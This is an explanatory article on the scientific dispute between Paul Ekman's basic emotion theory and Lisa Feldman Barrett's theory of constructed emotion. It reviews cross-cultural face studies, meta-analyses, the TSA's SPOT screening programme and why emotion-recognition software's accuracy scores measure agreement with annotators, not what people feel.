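# The Ekman–Barrett dispute over basic emotions and the limits on AI emotion recognition

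## Ekman's basic emotions and Barrett's alternative, 1967 to 2018

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a person's face shows what the person feels. Charles Darwin thought that people everywhere express the same states of mind in much the same way, and in the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Ekman set out to test the idea. His conclusion, known as basic emotion theory, was that a small set of emotions evolved, that all humans share them, and that each has a characteristic expression. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is one of the theory's most prominent critics. According to her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each instance of emotion from bodily sensation, past experience and learned concepts, so there is no particular reason for fear or anger to have its own facial expression. The disagreement matters in practice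 because airport screeners and software companies have relied on Ekman's view.

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing facial movements from what they mean. A facial configuration is a pattern of muscle movements, such as a scowl. The term describes only the movements, not what the person feels. Concluding from a scowl that someone is angry is a reverse inference, from the face back to the emotion that supposedly caused it. This inference works only if angry people usually scowl and people who are just concentrating usually don't.

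### Ekman's theory

In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) called his account "more of a research agenda than a theory". The account covers six emotions: anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. By "basic" he meant that these are separate states, rather than points on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant, and that evolution shaped them to deal with recurring problems such as danger or loss.

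Ekman listed nine characteristics of a basic emotion. Three distinguish one emotion from another: a distinctive signal that is the same in every culture, a distinctive pattern of bodily response, and a distinctive kind of triggering event. The other six distinguish emotions from moods, traits and disorders: other primates have the emotion too, its various responses are coordinated, it starts quickly, it ends soon, the appraisal behind it is automatic, and people don't choose to have it. Ekman thought the evidence was strongest for the facial signal, though weaker for surprise than for the other emotions.

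Ekman thought each emotion had a family of related expressions rather than a single face. He and his collaborator Wallace Friesen had described more than 60 expressions of anger. In all of them, the brows come down and together, the upper eyelid rises and the lips tighten, while other movements vary with the person and the occasion. Barrett's theory does not require these shared movements, so they matter more to the dispute than the number of variants.

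Ekman explained cultural differences in facial expression by display rules, which are learned rules about who may show which emotion, to whom, and when. Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, described the main experiment behind the idea. A hidden camera filmed students in Tokyo and California while they watched a neutral travelogue and unpleasant films, including films of surgery and accidents. When the students were alone, the Japanese and the Americans made virtually the same facial movements at the same points. When a scientist in a white coat sat with them, the Japanese covered negative expressions with smiles more than the Americans did.

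The psychologist Alan Fridlund objected that nobody knew what the students had felt when they were alone. Ekman had collected the students' own reports but never analysed them, because he thought the same display rules would distort what a Japanese student told an authority figure. He relied instead on earlier work in which such films produced the same physiological response in both countries. The possible distortion is a fair reason to distrust the reports, but setting them aside leaves what the students felt as an assumption. Display rules also make the theory harder to test, since a missing expression can always be explained as a hidden one. Ekman accepted that people can feel an emotion without showing it and can put on an expression without feeling the emotion, which limits what anyone can read from a single face.

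Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978 to measure faces without interpreting feelings. A trained coder breaks a face down into numbered action units, each representing a visible movement. In a smile, action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. If the muscle around the eye also contracts and lifts the cheeks, the coder adds action unit 6 and writes the smile as 6 + 12. This code only describes the face. Ekman also claimed, following the nineteenth-century neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne, that 6 + 12 accompanies real enjoyment and 12 alone does not. Researchers can use the coding without accepting this claim, and *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review Barrett and colleagues published in 2019, includes a chart of the same action units.

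### The Fore study

Ekman's first results came from literate countries, where people might have learned the expressions from films and magazines. In 1967 he went to Papua New Guinea to work with the South Fore, most of whom had met few outsiders and had never seen a photograph or film. Ekman and Friesen published the best-known study in 1971 as *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion*. They tested 189 adults and 130 children, according to Vaninetti's *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique* (2023).

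A member of the Fore read each participant a short story and asked the participant to point to the face that fitted it. In the sadness story a man's child has died and he feels very sad. In the fear story he is alone in his house without a knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig is standing in the doorway. Adults chose among three photographs, so guessing would give 33% correct. Children chose between two, so guessing would give 50%. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, an online textbook chapter, reproduces the original results. The adult figures, gathered by story, are these:

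| Story | Sets of photographs | Adults choosing the predicted face |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 4 | 86–100% |
| Anger | 3 | 82–87% |
| Sadness | 5 | 69–87% |
| Disgust | 2 | 77–89% |
| Surprise | 2 | 65–71% |
| Fear, with no surprised face on offer | 4 | 64–87% |
| Fear, with a surprised face on offer | 3 | 28–52% |

The study is usually summarized as finding 80 to 90% agreement, which is true of 12 of these 23 sets. The last row is the clear exception. When the choices included a surprised face, about half the adults or fewer picked the frightened face for the fear story about the man and the pig, and in one set the figure fell below chance. The confusion ran mainly in one direction, since 71% picked the surprised face for the surprise story when a frightened face was also among the choices. Children did better overall (76 to 100%), but Ekman and Friesen never gave them the fear story with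 a surprised face as the alternative.

Ekman also asked some of the Fore to pose the expressions and showed the videotapes to Americans. The Americans recognised the poses, except that they too could not tell fear from surprise. In *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, his final report to the US defence research agency that had funded the work, Ekman (1972) wrote that the team had "conclusively settled a controversial issue". He suggested that the armed forces could use the findings to train personnel who deal with other cultures.

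### Did the method steer the answers?

The stories replaced an earlier method, in which Fore participants picked an emotion word for each photograph. The results of that method, which Ekman, Friesen and Richard Sorenson reported in 1969, were much less tidy. Penn State's table lists 46 to 54% for fear, depending on the language of the test, and 29 to 44% for disgust. Among those who answered in the Fore language, 56% called the sad face angry. Ekman changed the method because people who cannot read have to hold a spoken list of words in mind, which is tiring and error-prone. But the stories also add information that a face alone lacks, since all six describe a situation and four name the feeling outright.

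The psychologist James Russell made the general form of this criticism in 1994. In nearly all the cross-cultural studies, participants had to choose from a short list of emotion words or stories, and Russell argued that the list itself could produce much of the agreement. If the options are happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad, a viewer who sees only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated can narrow them to afraid, angry and disgusted. Guessing among those three gives the right answer a third of the time, twice the one in six that researchers would take as chance, although the viewer has recognised no specific emotion. The Fore happiness sets are open to a similar reading, because each contained only one smiling face and a participant could pick it just by telling pleasant from unpleasant.

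Ekman replied that if the words on the list had no connection with the faces, people would have disagreed about which word to use, both within and between cultures, and they did not. This argument refutes the idea that expressions are arbitrary, but Russell's case did not depend on that idea. Ekman's experimental evidence was stronger. Several researchers had let people in countries including Britain, France, Greece, Malaysia and the United States describe faces in their own words, and had found similar answers. In one of Russell's own studies, with Canadians, Greeks and Japanese, the most frequent free answer matched Ekman's label in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was that the Japanese called the fear photograph "surprise". Ekman conceded that two of the earlier teams had said little about how they sorted free answers into categories. Apart from the Temuans, an aboriginal group in Malaysia,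 the people in these studies were not isolated from Western media.

Sorenson, who had been on the first New Guinea expedition, later described how discussion between translators and participants might have led them to the answer the experimenter wanted. Ekman answered that Sorenson had left before the team introduced its precautions. He also pointed to the anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who took his method to the Dani of West Irian to prove him wrong and got nearly identical findings. Their replication is good evidence against experimenter bias, but it does not answer Russell's criticism, because they used the same method.

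The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence against universality. In *Facial Expression and Emotion* (1993), Ekman wrote that no one had found an expression that 70% of one group labeled as one emotion and a similar share of another group labeled as a different one. This standard is very hard for critics to meet. The 56% of Fore speakers who saw anger in the sad face would not meet it, and neither would a culture whose members disagreed among themselves. Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, who also supported universality, proposed a standard for the universality claim itself to meet. They suggested in 1999 that between 70 and 90% of people should match a face to the predicted emotion.

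### The theory of constructed emotion

Barrett set out her alternative in full in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016), starting from how the brain regulates the body. According to *Understanding Emotions*, the brain builds an internal model from past experience and uses it to predict what will happen next and how to respond. Signals from the body and the outside world then either match the prediction or produce a prediction error, which the brain works to reduce. At this level, a person feels core affect, a blend of pleasantness or unpleasantness with a degree of arousal. Core affect becomes a specific emotion when the brain categorises it using a learned concept. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* reports Barrett's description of an emotion as "the brain's best guess" about what the sensations mean.

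In Barrett's account, a racing heart does not by itself determine which emotion a person feels. When a singer's heart races before she goes on stage, her brain interprets the heartbeat by drawing on earlier evenings that felt similar. If those evenings went badly, the concept that fits best may be fear, and she feels afraid and looks for a way out. If she has learned from other performers to treat a pounding heart as readiness, she feels excitement instead. Ekman would expect fear to have its own bodily pattern. He and the psychologist Robert Levenson reported that different facial expressions went with different activity in the autonomic nervous system, and they repeated the finding in West Sumatra.

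Some researchers reject Barrett's starting point. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defends Rolls's rival theory, in which emotions are states produced by rewards and punishments, and argues that Barrett's emphasis on signals from inside the body fits the evidence poorly.

The two theories make different predictions about the singer's face. Under basic emotion theory, fear should move her face towards the wide-eyed fear configuration unless she hides it. Under Barrett's theory, she might gasp, go blank or grin, depending on the situation, and another person might make the same face in a quite different state. Barrett's theory also predicts variation in how observers read her face. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, a study on which Barrett was the senior author,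 predicted that people with different languages and customs should see different emotions in the same photograph, and that agreement should rise when the experimenter supplies emotion words or describes a situation. Basic emotion theory treats recognition as an evolved ability that should need neither, so researchers can test the two theories against each other by removing the words and descriptions.

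### The Himba, the Trobrianders and Matemo Island

For decades, hardly anyone ran that test with people outside the reach of Western media. Interest returned in the 2010s, which *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* links to psychologists' failures at the time to replicate well-known findings in several fields.

Maria Gendron, then a researcher in Barrett's laboratory, took 36 photographs to two remote villages of the Himba, seminomadic herders in north-western Namibia. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Participants sorted the photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same thing. Half sorted freely, and half heard a list of the six terms in their own language before and during the task. Gendron and colleagues compared results from 54 Himba with those from visitors to a science museum in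 Boston.

Without emotion words, neither the Himba nor the Americans sorted the faces into the six piles expected if the expressions were universally obvious. The Himba grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed "fear" faces together, but they mixed the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. They also tended to name their piles by actions, such as laughing or looking, while the Americans named feelings. The Americans merged sadness with disgust, but sorted the faces into six clean groups when they heard the words. The words changed the Himba sorting much less, and smiles and wide eyes remained the only clear emotional groups.

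These results support Barrett on the main point, that agreement depends partly on the words in the task, but the support is weaker than it first appears. On the researchers' measure of how consistently people kept each expression together, the Himba scored 50% and the Americans 67%. Hearing the words raised scores across both groups only from 54% to 59%, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Himba's grouping of wide-eyed faces could also count in Ekman's favour. Gendron and colleagues suggested that the Himba may have noticed high arousal rather than fear, but acknowledged that they could not tell because the photographs included no surprised faces, which the Fore had struggled to distinguish from fearful ones. In Medical Xpress's *Your face says it all?* (2014), a Northeastern University press release, Barrett stated her conclusion without these qualifications: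 "Emotions are not universally perceived. Everything that's predicated on that is a mistake."

A second team, which included Russell, stayed closer to Ekman's method. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (2016), worked with children and adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and on Matemo Island in Mozambique. The two fieldworkers learned the local languages and spent months in each place. They showed each child six faces, five emotional and one neutral, and asked the child to touch the face showing a named emotion, such as happiness or anger. Schoolchildren in Madrid did the same task as the Trobrianders.

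| Emotion word | Trobriand Islands (68 children) | Matemo Island (36) | Madrid (113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 58% | 56% | 100% |
| Sadness | 46% | 22% | 98% |
| Anger | 7% | 22% | 91% |
| Fear | 31% | 53% | 93% |
| Disgust | 25% | 39% | 83% |

No figure from either island reaches Haidt and Keltner's 70%. Using video clips instead of photographs made no difference on Matemo. When asked to identify anger, the Trobriand children touched the gasping "fear" face (30%) more often than the scowl.

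The children's answers followed a pattern that fits Russell's older argument fairly well. A child who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would pick the right one of the four unpleasant faces 25% of the time. Accuracy across the four unpleasant emotions averaged 27% in the Trobriands and 34% on Matemo. Crivelli and colleagues' statistical analysis also fits the argument, since pleasantness accounted for 67% of the pattern in the Trobriand answers and activation (how aroused a face looks) for another 30%.

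The exact numbers call for some caution. Each Trobriand child answered about only one emotion, so the 7% for anger comes from 15 children making two choices each. Some children also chose the neutral face instead of the smile, which Crivelli and colleagues thought might explain why happiness scored some 30 points lower than in older studies. They added that the islanders might well have their own facial signals for these emotions, which the standard photographs would miss. Even so, details of procedure can't easily explain the gap between 32% overall in the Trobriands and 93% in Madrid, because both groups did the same task.

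### Ekman's reply and the survey

Barrett took her case to the public in *The New York Times* on February 28, 2014. Ekman and Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in *HuffPost*. They complained that such a dispute belonged in scientific journals, then argued that Darwin had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. Barrett had used faces outside that set, they said, and so had not tested the theory. They added that researchers had replicated the labelling of the set nearly 200 times, and that people in rural India and the United States still agreed when Haidt and Keltner let them describe the faces in their own words.

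The number of replications is weak evidence against Barrett's criticism, because it counts studies in which people picked a term from a list, the feature she blames. The free descriptions from India are more relevant. Gendron and colleagues had checked their faces with online raters, who saw the intended emotion in all but a few of them. Two years later Crivelli and colleagues used standardised photographs of the facial configurations that basic emotion theory specifies, and agreement was still low.

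Ekman and Keltner argued more convincingly that photographs are only part of the evidence. They cited more than 100 studies of spontaneous expressions, along with work linking particular expressions to activity in the brain and body. These studies bear more directly on whether a face shows a feeling than people's judgments of photographs do. People could misread expressions that reliably signal emotion, or agree about posed expressions that hardly anyone makes when feeling the emotion.

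Most specialists still agreed with Ekman on universality. He surveyed emotion researchers in 2014 and published the results in 2016. Crivelli and colleagues, who were arguing against him, reported that a large majority had endorsed universal facial signals. The survey came before the Trobriand and Matemo results. Researchers later tested more small-scale societies in Africa and South America, and Gendron and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field and concluded that people there interpret facial movements in diverse ways.

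## The 2019 review of facial expressions and the research since

In an interview for the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Experts say "emotion recognition" lacks scientific foundation*, Barrett said that nobody had ever assessed the past century of research on faces and emotion as a whole, so the Association for Psychological Science brought together five scientists from different sides of the debate. They expected the review to take a few months, but it took two years. After going through more than 1,000 papers, they agreed unanimously that the research does not support the belief that people can readily infer someone's emotional state from facial movements.

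Barrett's co-authors were the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, the computer scientists Stacy Marsella and Aleix Martinez, and Seth Pollak, a psychologist who studies how children learn about emotion. Adolphs and Pollak had used posed photographs as "facial expressions of emotion" in earlier work, and the review cites those papers as examples of the problem. Barrett said the five held very different theoretical views, but the review's *Supplemental Material* lists Adolphs's approach, which defines emotions by their function, alongside Barrett's among the theories that predict highly variable expressions. Neither Ekman nor Keltner was an author, so the five authors' agreement is a little less surprising than it sounds.

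The five authors tested what they called the common view, that each emotion has one facial configuration from which others can read it. To show how widespread this view is, they asked 23 students and postdoctoral researchers to search Google for "emotional facial expressions". In 22 of the searches, the top result was an American Psychological Association article that described these expressions as universal and innate.

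Barrett and colleagues asked whether the research is strong enough to justify how schools, courts, security agencies and companies use it. They wrote that their paper is "not a referendum" on Ekman's theory, so someone can accept their conclusion and still think that a few emotions evolved. Keltner himself wrote with a colleague in 2017 that no set of facial movements matches every experience of an emotion.

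The failure of the common view would not establish the theory of constructed emotion either, since Ekman's theory also allows for angry people who don't scowl. Researchers would have to predict which situations produce which faces to choose between display rules and Barrett's explanation. Most experiments only compare the common view with chance, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that few make such predictions. They still concluded that faces vary well beyond what display rules, cultural "accents" and measurement error would produce. They had less evidence for this judgment on Ekman's theory than for their practical conclusion.

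### The four criteria

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for treating a scowl as a sign of anger:

- **Reliability:** people scowl when they are angry, and do so much more often than chance.
- **Specificity:** people rarely scowl when they are sad, confused, concentrating or suffering from indigestion.
- **Generalizability:** both patterns hold across studies, situations and populations, including infants, people born blind and small-scale societies.
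- **Validity:** the person really is angry, according to evidence other than the face.

Barrett and colleagues adapted Haidt and Keltner's standard for reliability. Rates of 70 to 90% count as strong evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate, 20 to 39% as weak, and anything lower as no support. They assumed that thresholds meant for observers' answers would also suit studies of how people move their faces. They also applied the thresholds to correlations, which is harder to justify, because a correlation of .30 does not mean that people made the face 30% of the time.

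Researchers almost never test validity. Barrett and colleagues conclude from the evidence that researchers cannot yet identify a particular emotion by measuring the body or brain. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Most experimenters therefore rely on what participants say they feel, or assume that a film or event produced the intended emotion. This weakens negative results as well as positive ones. If a film meant to anger people bores some of them instead, a low rate of scowling is partly due to the choice of film.

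### What faces do during emotion

The main figures come from the Spanish psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Their 2018 version covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, the predicted facial configuration appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, and averages for individual emotions ranged from 15 to 25%. In other studies, which compared how strongly the face moved with a measure of the emotion, the average correlation was .32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

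Barrett and colleagues charted the results of an earlier version of the analysis, in which people made the predicted facial movements more often than chance for every emotion except fear. Those results included studies that counted only part of a configuration, such as lowered brows without tightened lips. The rates for complete configurations were lower.

Studies outside the laboratory also suggest that people often feel an emotion without making the expression associated with it. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, produced the Duchenne smile that Ekman associated with real enjoyment. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In a study of families at home, children scowled in 16% of the situations that researchers classed as angry, but raised their voices in 42%.

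Infants are a useful test because they can't yet follow display rules. When researchers restrained the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry, 24% made the predicted angry face and 54% made the surprised one. During emotion, people born blind moved their faces much as sighted people did, and in both groups the reliability of the predicted configurations was weak or absent.

Much of the evidence that basic emotion theory most needs is missing. Barrett and colleagues could not find any study that systematically measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in remote, small-scale societies during emotional episodes. The studies of the Fore, Himba and Trobrianders mostly examine how people interpret faces. The specificity of facial expressions is also largely unknown, even in industrialised countries, because most researchers don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion.

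### From a scowl back to anger

The missing information on specificity matters because an observer has to make the reverse inference, from the scowl to anger. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this inference is right.

Suppose a person is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 10% of the time when not angry. Both numbers are only illustrative. For scowling during anger, Barrett gave an average of about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The probability that a scowl means anger is then:

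P(anger | scowl) = (0.25 × 0.05) ÷ (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

In 10,000 moments, this person is angry in 500 and scowls in 125 of them. The person also scowls in 950 of the other 9,500 moments, so only 125 of the 1,075 scowls, or about 12%, come from anger. Northeastern Global News' *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives the rate of scowling when angry as 30% instead of 25% for adults in urban cultures, which raises the share of scowls that come from anger only to 14%.

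Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Time spent angry | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 25% | 1% | 57% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 71% |

Even if the person scowled every time he or she was angry, about two scowls in three would still have another cause. Inferring anger from a scowl becomes more reliable if the person rarely scowls in other states, or if the observer knows the situation. Either helps more than a scowl with every bout of anger. The last row, for example, could describe someone in the middle of a bitter argument. A scowl is evidence of anger in all these cases. In the original example, it raises the probability of anger from 5% to 12%, but an observer who inferred anger from every scowl would usually be wrong.

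### What observers infer

People agree about the meaning of posed faces much more than the production figures would suggest. In 2002, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants. Observers usually picked the predicted emotion, with strong agreement when the person in the photograph came from their own culture and moderate agreement otherwise. But in 95% of the studies, participants chose their answer from a short list, the method Russell had criticised in 1994.

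Martinez and a colleague later asked speakers of several languages to name facial configurations in their own words. For the faces closest to the standard set, the predicted word or a synonym made up 49% of answers for happiness, 40% for anger, 37% for sadness, 35% for fear, 32% for surprise and 25% for disgust. The same researchers had earlier searched millions of internet images and found 17 configurations associated with happiness, five with anger and one with disgust.

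Barrett and colleagues' grades fall as participants get more freedom to answer:

| Task and population | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list, industrialised countries | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Own words, industrialised countries | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Choosing from a list, small-scale societies, before 2008 | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Choosing from a list, small-scale societies, since 2008 | Weak to moderate | Unsupported |
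| Own words, small-scale societies, before 2008 | Unsupported to strong | Variable |
| Own words, small-scale societies, since 2008 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The one strong result for people in small-scale societies using their own words came from 15 Sadong people in Borneo. It is doubtful because Sorenson described the task as free naming, but his 1969 paper with Ekman and Friesen reports the same sample size and pattern of errors for a task where people chose from a list.

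The newer study most relevant to evolution tested the Hadza of Tanzania, who still hunt and gather in a landscape similar to the one in which the expressions supposedly evolved. After hearing a short story, Hadza participants chose the predicted face more often than chance when the other face differed in pleasantness, such as a smile against a scowl. Of the 27 participants with little outside contact, only 12 reliably matched the wide-eyed face to the fear story. When Hadza participants used their own words, 65% called the scowling face angry, which is moderate reliability. But they often called the frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry too, which is a clear failure of specificity.

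### Recommendations and replies

Barrett and colleagues advised readers of emotion research to replace "accuracy" with "agreement" and "emotion recognition" with "emotion inference". If nobody knows what the person in a photograph felt, agreement among observers doesn't show that they are right. Barrett and colleagues wanted scientists to follow individual people through many everyday situations, recording voice, posture, bodily changes and surroundings as well as the face. They told companies that it was premature to draw conclusions about feelings from facial movements.

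In an article published alongside Barrett's review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner also rejected the simple match between six emotions and six facial expressions, but drew a more optimistic conclusion. They argued that people express more than 20 emotions with the voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. A model limited to six emotions would miss a smile of embarrassment or a sympathetic sound. They proposed mapping these expressions with large-scale statistics and machine learning.

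The two teams therefore recommended similar research but disagreed on whether the existing evidence already shows distinctive expressions for so many emotions. Barrett and colleagues objected that studies of the additional emotions are far fewer and use the same methods as the older work. They cited a literature search by Durán and Fernández-Dols that found more than 700 entries for the six standard emotions and fewer than 70 for a list that included love, shame and guilt. Specificity is also harder to achieve with more emotions, because each face then has more possible meanings, though including the voice and body could help. Cowen and colleagues make a stronger case for combining the face, voice and body than for reading 20 emotions from the face alone.

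Durán and Fernández-Dols updated their meta-analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). In studies that used FACS to code complete expressions, they found that the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was only .13, below the threshold for weak evidence. Looser definitions give higher figures. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites pooled results from 76 studies and 4,487 people, with an average correlation of .31 and an average proportion of .22.

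Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analysis. They noted that the association was larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded relevant studies, including some of amusement, and that including them would have made the effects larger.

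Both teams can be right, because they were using different standards. A correlation of .31 is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected, and it counts against any claim that the predicted expressions are mere convention. But it leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained, far too much to diagnose an individual's emotion. The .13 figure is harder to interpret without data on specificity. Complete expressions are rare during emotion, but they may be even rarer at other times, in which case seeing one could be quite informative.

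### The faces infants see

Researchers have also tested the standard expressions by counting how often people encounter them. In November 2026, KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* described a study in *Communications Psychology* led by Katie Hoemann and Jeffrey Girard of the University of Kansas. The researchers analysed monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months. The infants rarely saw full faces. When they did, the face exactly matched the standard happy expression 12% of the time, and the other standard expressions were rarer.

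Hoemann concluded that infants must also learn about emotion from other sources, such as words, touch and the situation. This conclusion is reasonable and fits Barrett's emphasis on learned concepts. However, the 12% is a share of the time infants spent looking at faces, and the adults were presumably not happy for all of that time, so it does not measure reliability. A rare expression can also be reliable, as basic emotion theory would expect of the fear face in a safe home.

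### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Cowen and several colleagues used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to classify facial expressions in millions of online videos from around the world. They compared the expressions with the situations in the videos and reported that similar expressions occur in similar situations in different regions.

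Barrett objects that a network of this kind has learned human labels. If people taught it which faces to call "amused", its output shows what those people would have called a new face, and nobody checked what the person in the video felt. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, similarly noted that developers of several automatic tools had assumed that faces match feelings. More videos don't solve this problem, because they add more inferences of the same kind.

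The objection is sound about feelings, but it doesn't refute the finding about situations. If the label "amused" were arbitrary, the faces that received it should appear no more often in comic videos than in others. A consistent link across regions would show that certain facial movements and situations go together, whatever the raters called them. This holds only if the network classifies the face without using clues from the rest of the scene. Barrett's theory is compatible with a link between faces and situations, since it predicts that expressions depend on context. Similarity across distant cultures is harder for it to explain, although people who post videos online also have a good deal of culture in common. Barrett and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the internet is a curated version of reality.

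Barrett has not changed her mind. In Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (November 30, 2026), she explained why context matters and why machine learning has not settled the question. The article opens with software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. A painting has no feelings, so these scores can only describe how the picture fits the program's categories.

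Barrett's argument applies even to software that detects facial movements accurately. In 2019 she told the ACLU of Massachusetts that the best algorithms were very good at detecting these movements under ideal conditions, but "not equipped to infer what those facial movements mean". In a 2017 contest using less controlled images, accuracy at detecting individual movements fell below 83%. Better software can reduce those errors, but it cannot make a scowl any more specific to anger. A system would have more evidence if it also took account of the conversation, the setting and the person's usual behaviour, and Barrett and colleagues accepted that facial movements might become diagnostic when combined with such information.

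## Emotion recognition products and their critics

A typical face-based product first finds a face in a photograph or video frame. It then measures features such as the position of the lip corners and brows, and turns the measurements into a score for each emotion on a fixed list. It might score a woman who lowers her brows on a video call as 70% angry, 20% neutral and 10% sad. Developers usually build the last step by training a neural network on images that people have labelled, so that it learns which features go with which label.

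*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) examined two popular collections of facial images gathered from the internet. AffectNet has about 300,000 images that annotators sorted by hand into Ekman's six emotions, plus contempt and neutral. RAF-DB has almost 30,000 and leaves out contempt. One of the best models trained on AffectNet matched its labels 66% of the time, and one of the best trained on RAF-DB matched its labels 89% of the time.

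### What an accuracy score measures

Barrett's objection to Cowen's neural network applies here too, because these percentages measure agreement with the annotators, not with what the people in the pictures felt. If the woman on the video call was only concentrating but the annotators called her angry, a product scores higher for labeling her "angry" than for labeling her "neutral".

If, for illustration, the labels matched people's real feelings in half of the images, a model with 89% accuracy against those labels would be right about the feeling in between 39% and 61% of the images. It would be right in 39% if it differed from the annotators only where they were right, and in 61% if it differed only where they were wrong and named the real feeling every time.

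Many of the people in the pictures may not have felt the emotion. Khan and Stinson judged 41% of 761 sampled images to be posed. This figure is rough, partly because they counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, which relies on Ekman's disputed claim about real enjoyment. They also sampled each emotion label equally, so the figure does not describe the full collections, where happy faces dominate. Still, some of their other signs of posing, such as a recognisable film actor, don't depend on any theory of smiles. Models do worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones, so a test full of posed faces will probably overstate a product's accuracy.

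### Airport screening

The US government applied similar ideas in airports, using human observers instead of software. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Ekman (2011) told a House subcommittee that he had advised the programme from 2003, at first without pay, and that he now had a contract to provide online training.

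Officers scanned the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception and added up points for each passenger. They searched and questioned anyone who scored too high, which took 13 minutes on average. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.

Ekman argued that people who lie under threat of severe punishment give the same involuntary signs whatever the lie is about. In one experiment with members of extremist groups, the inner corners of the eyebrows rose 19 times, and 16 of those times the person was lying. Emotion research often lacks this kind of evidence on specificity, but the result rests on very few cases, and the study was still unpublished. He also cited a government study he had not yet seen, which reportedly found that SPOT identified wrongdoers more than 50 times as often as random selection did.

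The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, called that study inconclusive in *Aviation Security* (2013), partly because officers knew which passengers had been selected at random. GAO also looked at reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection, in which human observers were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. TSA cut its list from 94 indicators to 36 and submitted 178 sources to support them. *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources offered valid evidence, for eight of the indicators, and that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces and similar material. TSA ended the programme in fiscal year 2017, and its officials described the audit as one of several reasons for reducing the number of officers.

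SPOT had to infer dangerous intent from fear, but a passenger can be afraid without planning to hurt anyone, so the audit does not settle whether basic emotion theory is correct. Dangerous intent is also extremely rare. Ekman counted six terrorists among the 29 million travellers who used Newark Airport in 2001. Even if officers had flagged all six and only 1% of everyone else, they would have stopped about 48,000 innocent people for each terrorist. Ekman answered that a flag led to a short conversation, not an arrest. That makes each mistake less harmful but does not reduce the number of mistakes.

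### Three objections to commercial software

Software companies adopted much the same list of emotions. Microsoft's Emotion API let other companies' programs send in images of faces and get back emotion scores. Microsoft described the emotions on its list, including contempt, as "cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular facial expressions, a description that Barrett and her co-authors quoted.

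The *2019 AI Now Report*, from the AI Now Institute at New York University, urged regulators to ban emotion recognition in "important decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities", such as hiring, insurance pricing and the assessment of pain, and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a warning titled *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people*, in which deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said these products "may not work yet, or indeed ever".

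Critics often combine several complaints that rest on different evidence and have different remedies. One is that inferring feelings from faces is invalid. The 2019 review is the main support for this complaint, and a vendor can't rebut it with a high accuracy score if the score only measures agreement with annotators.

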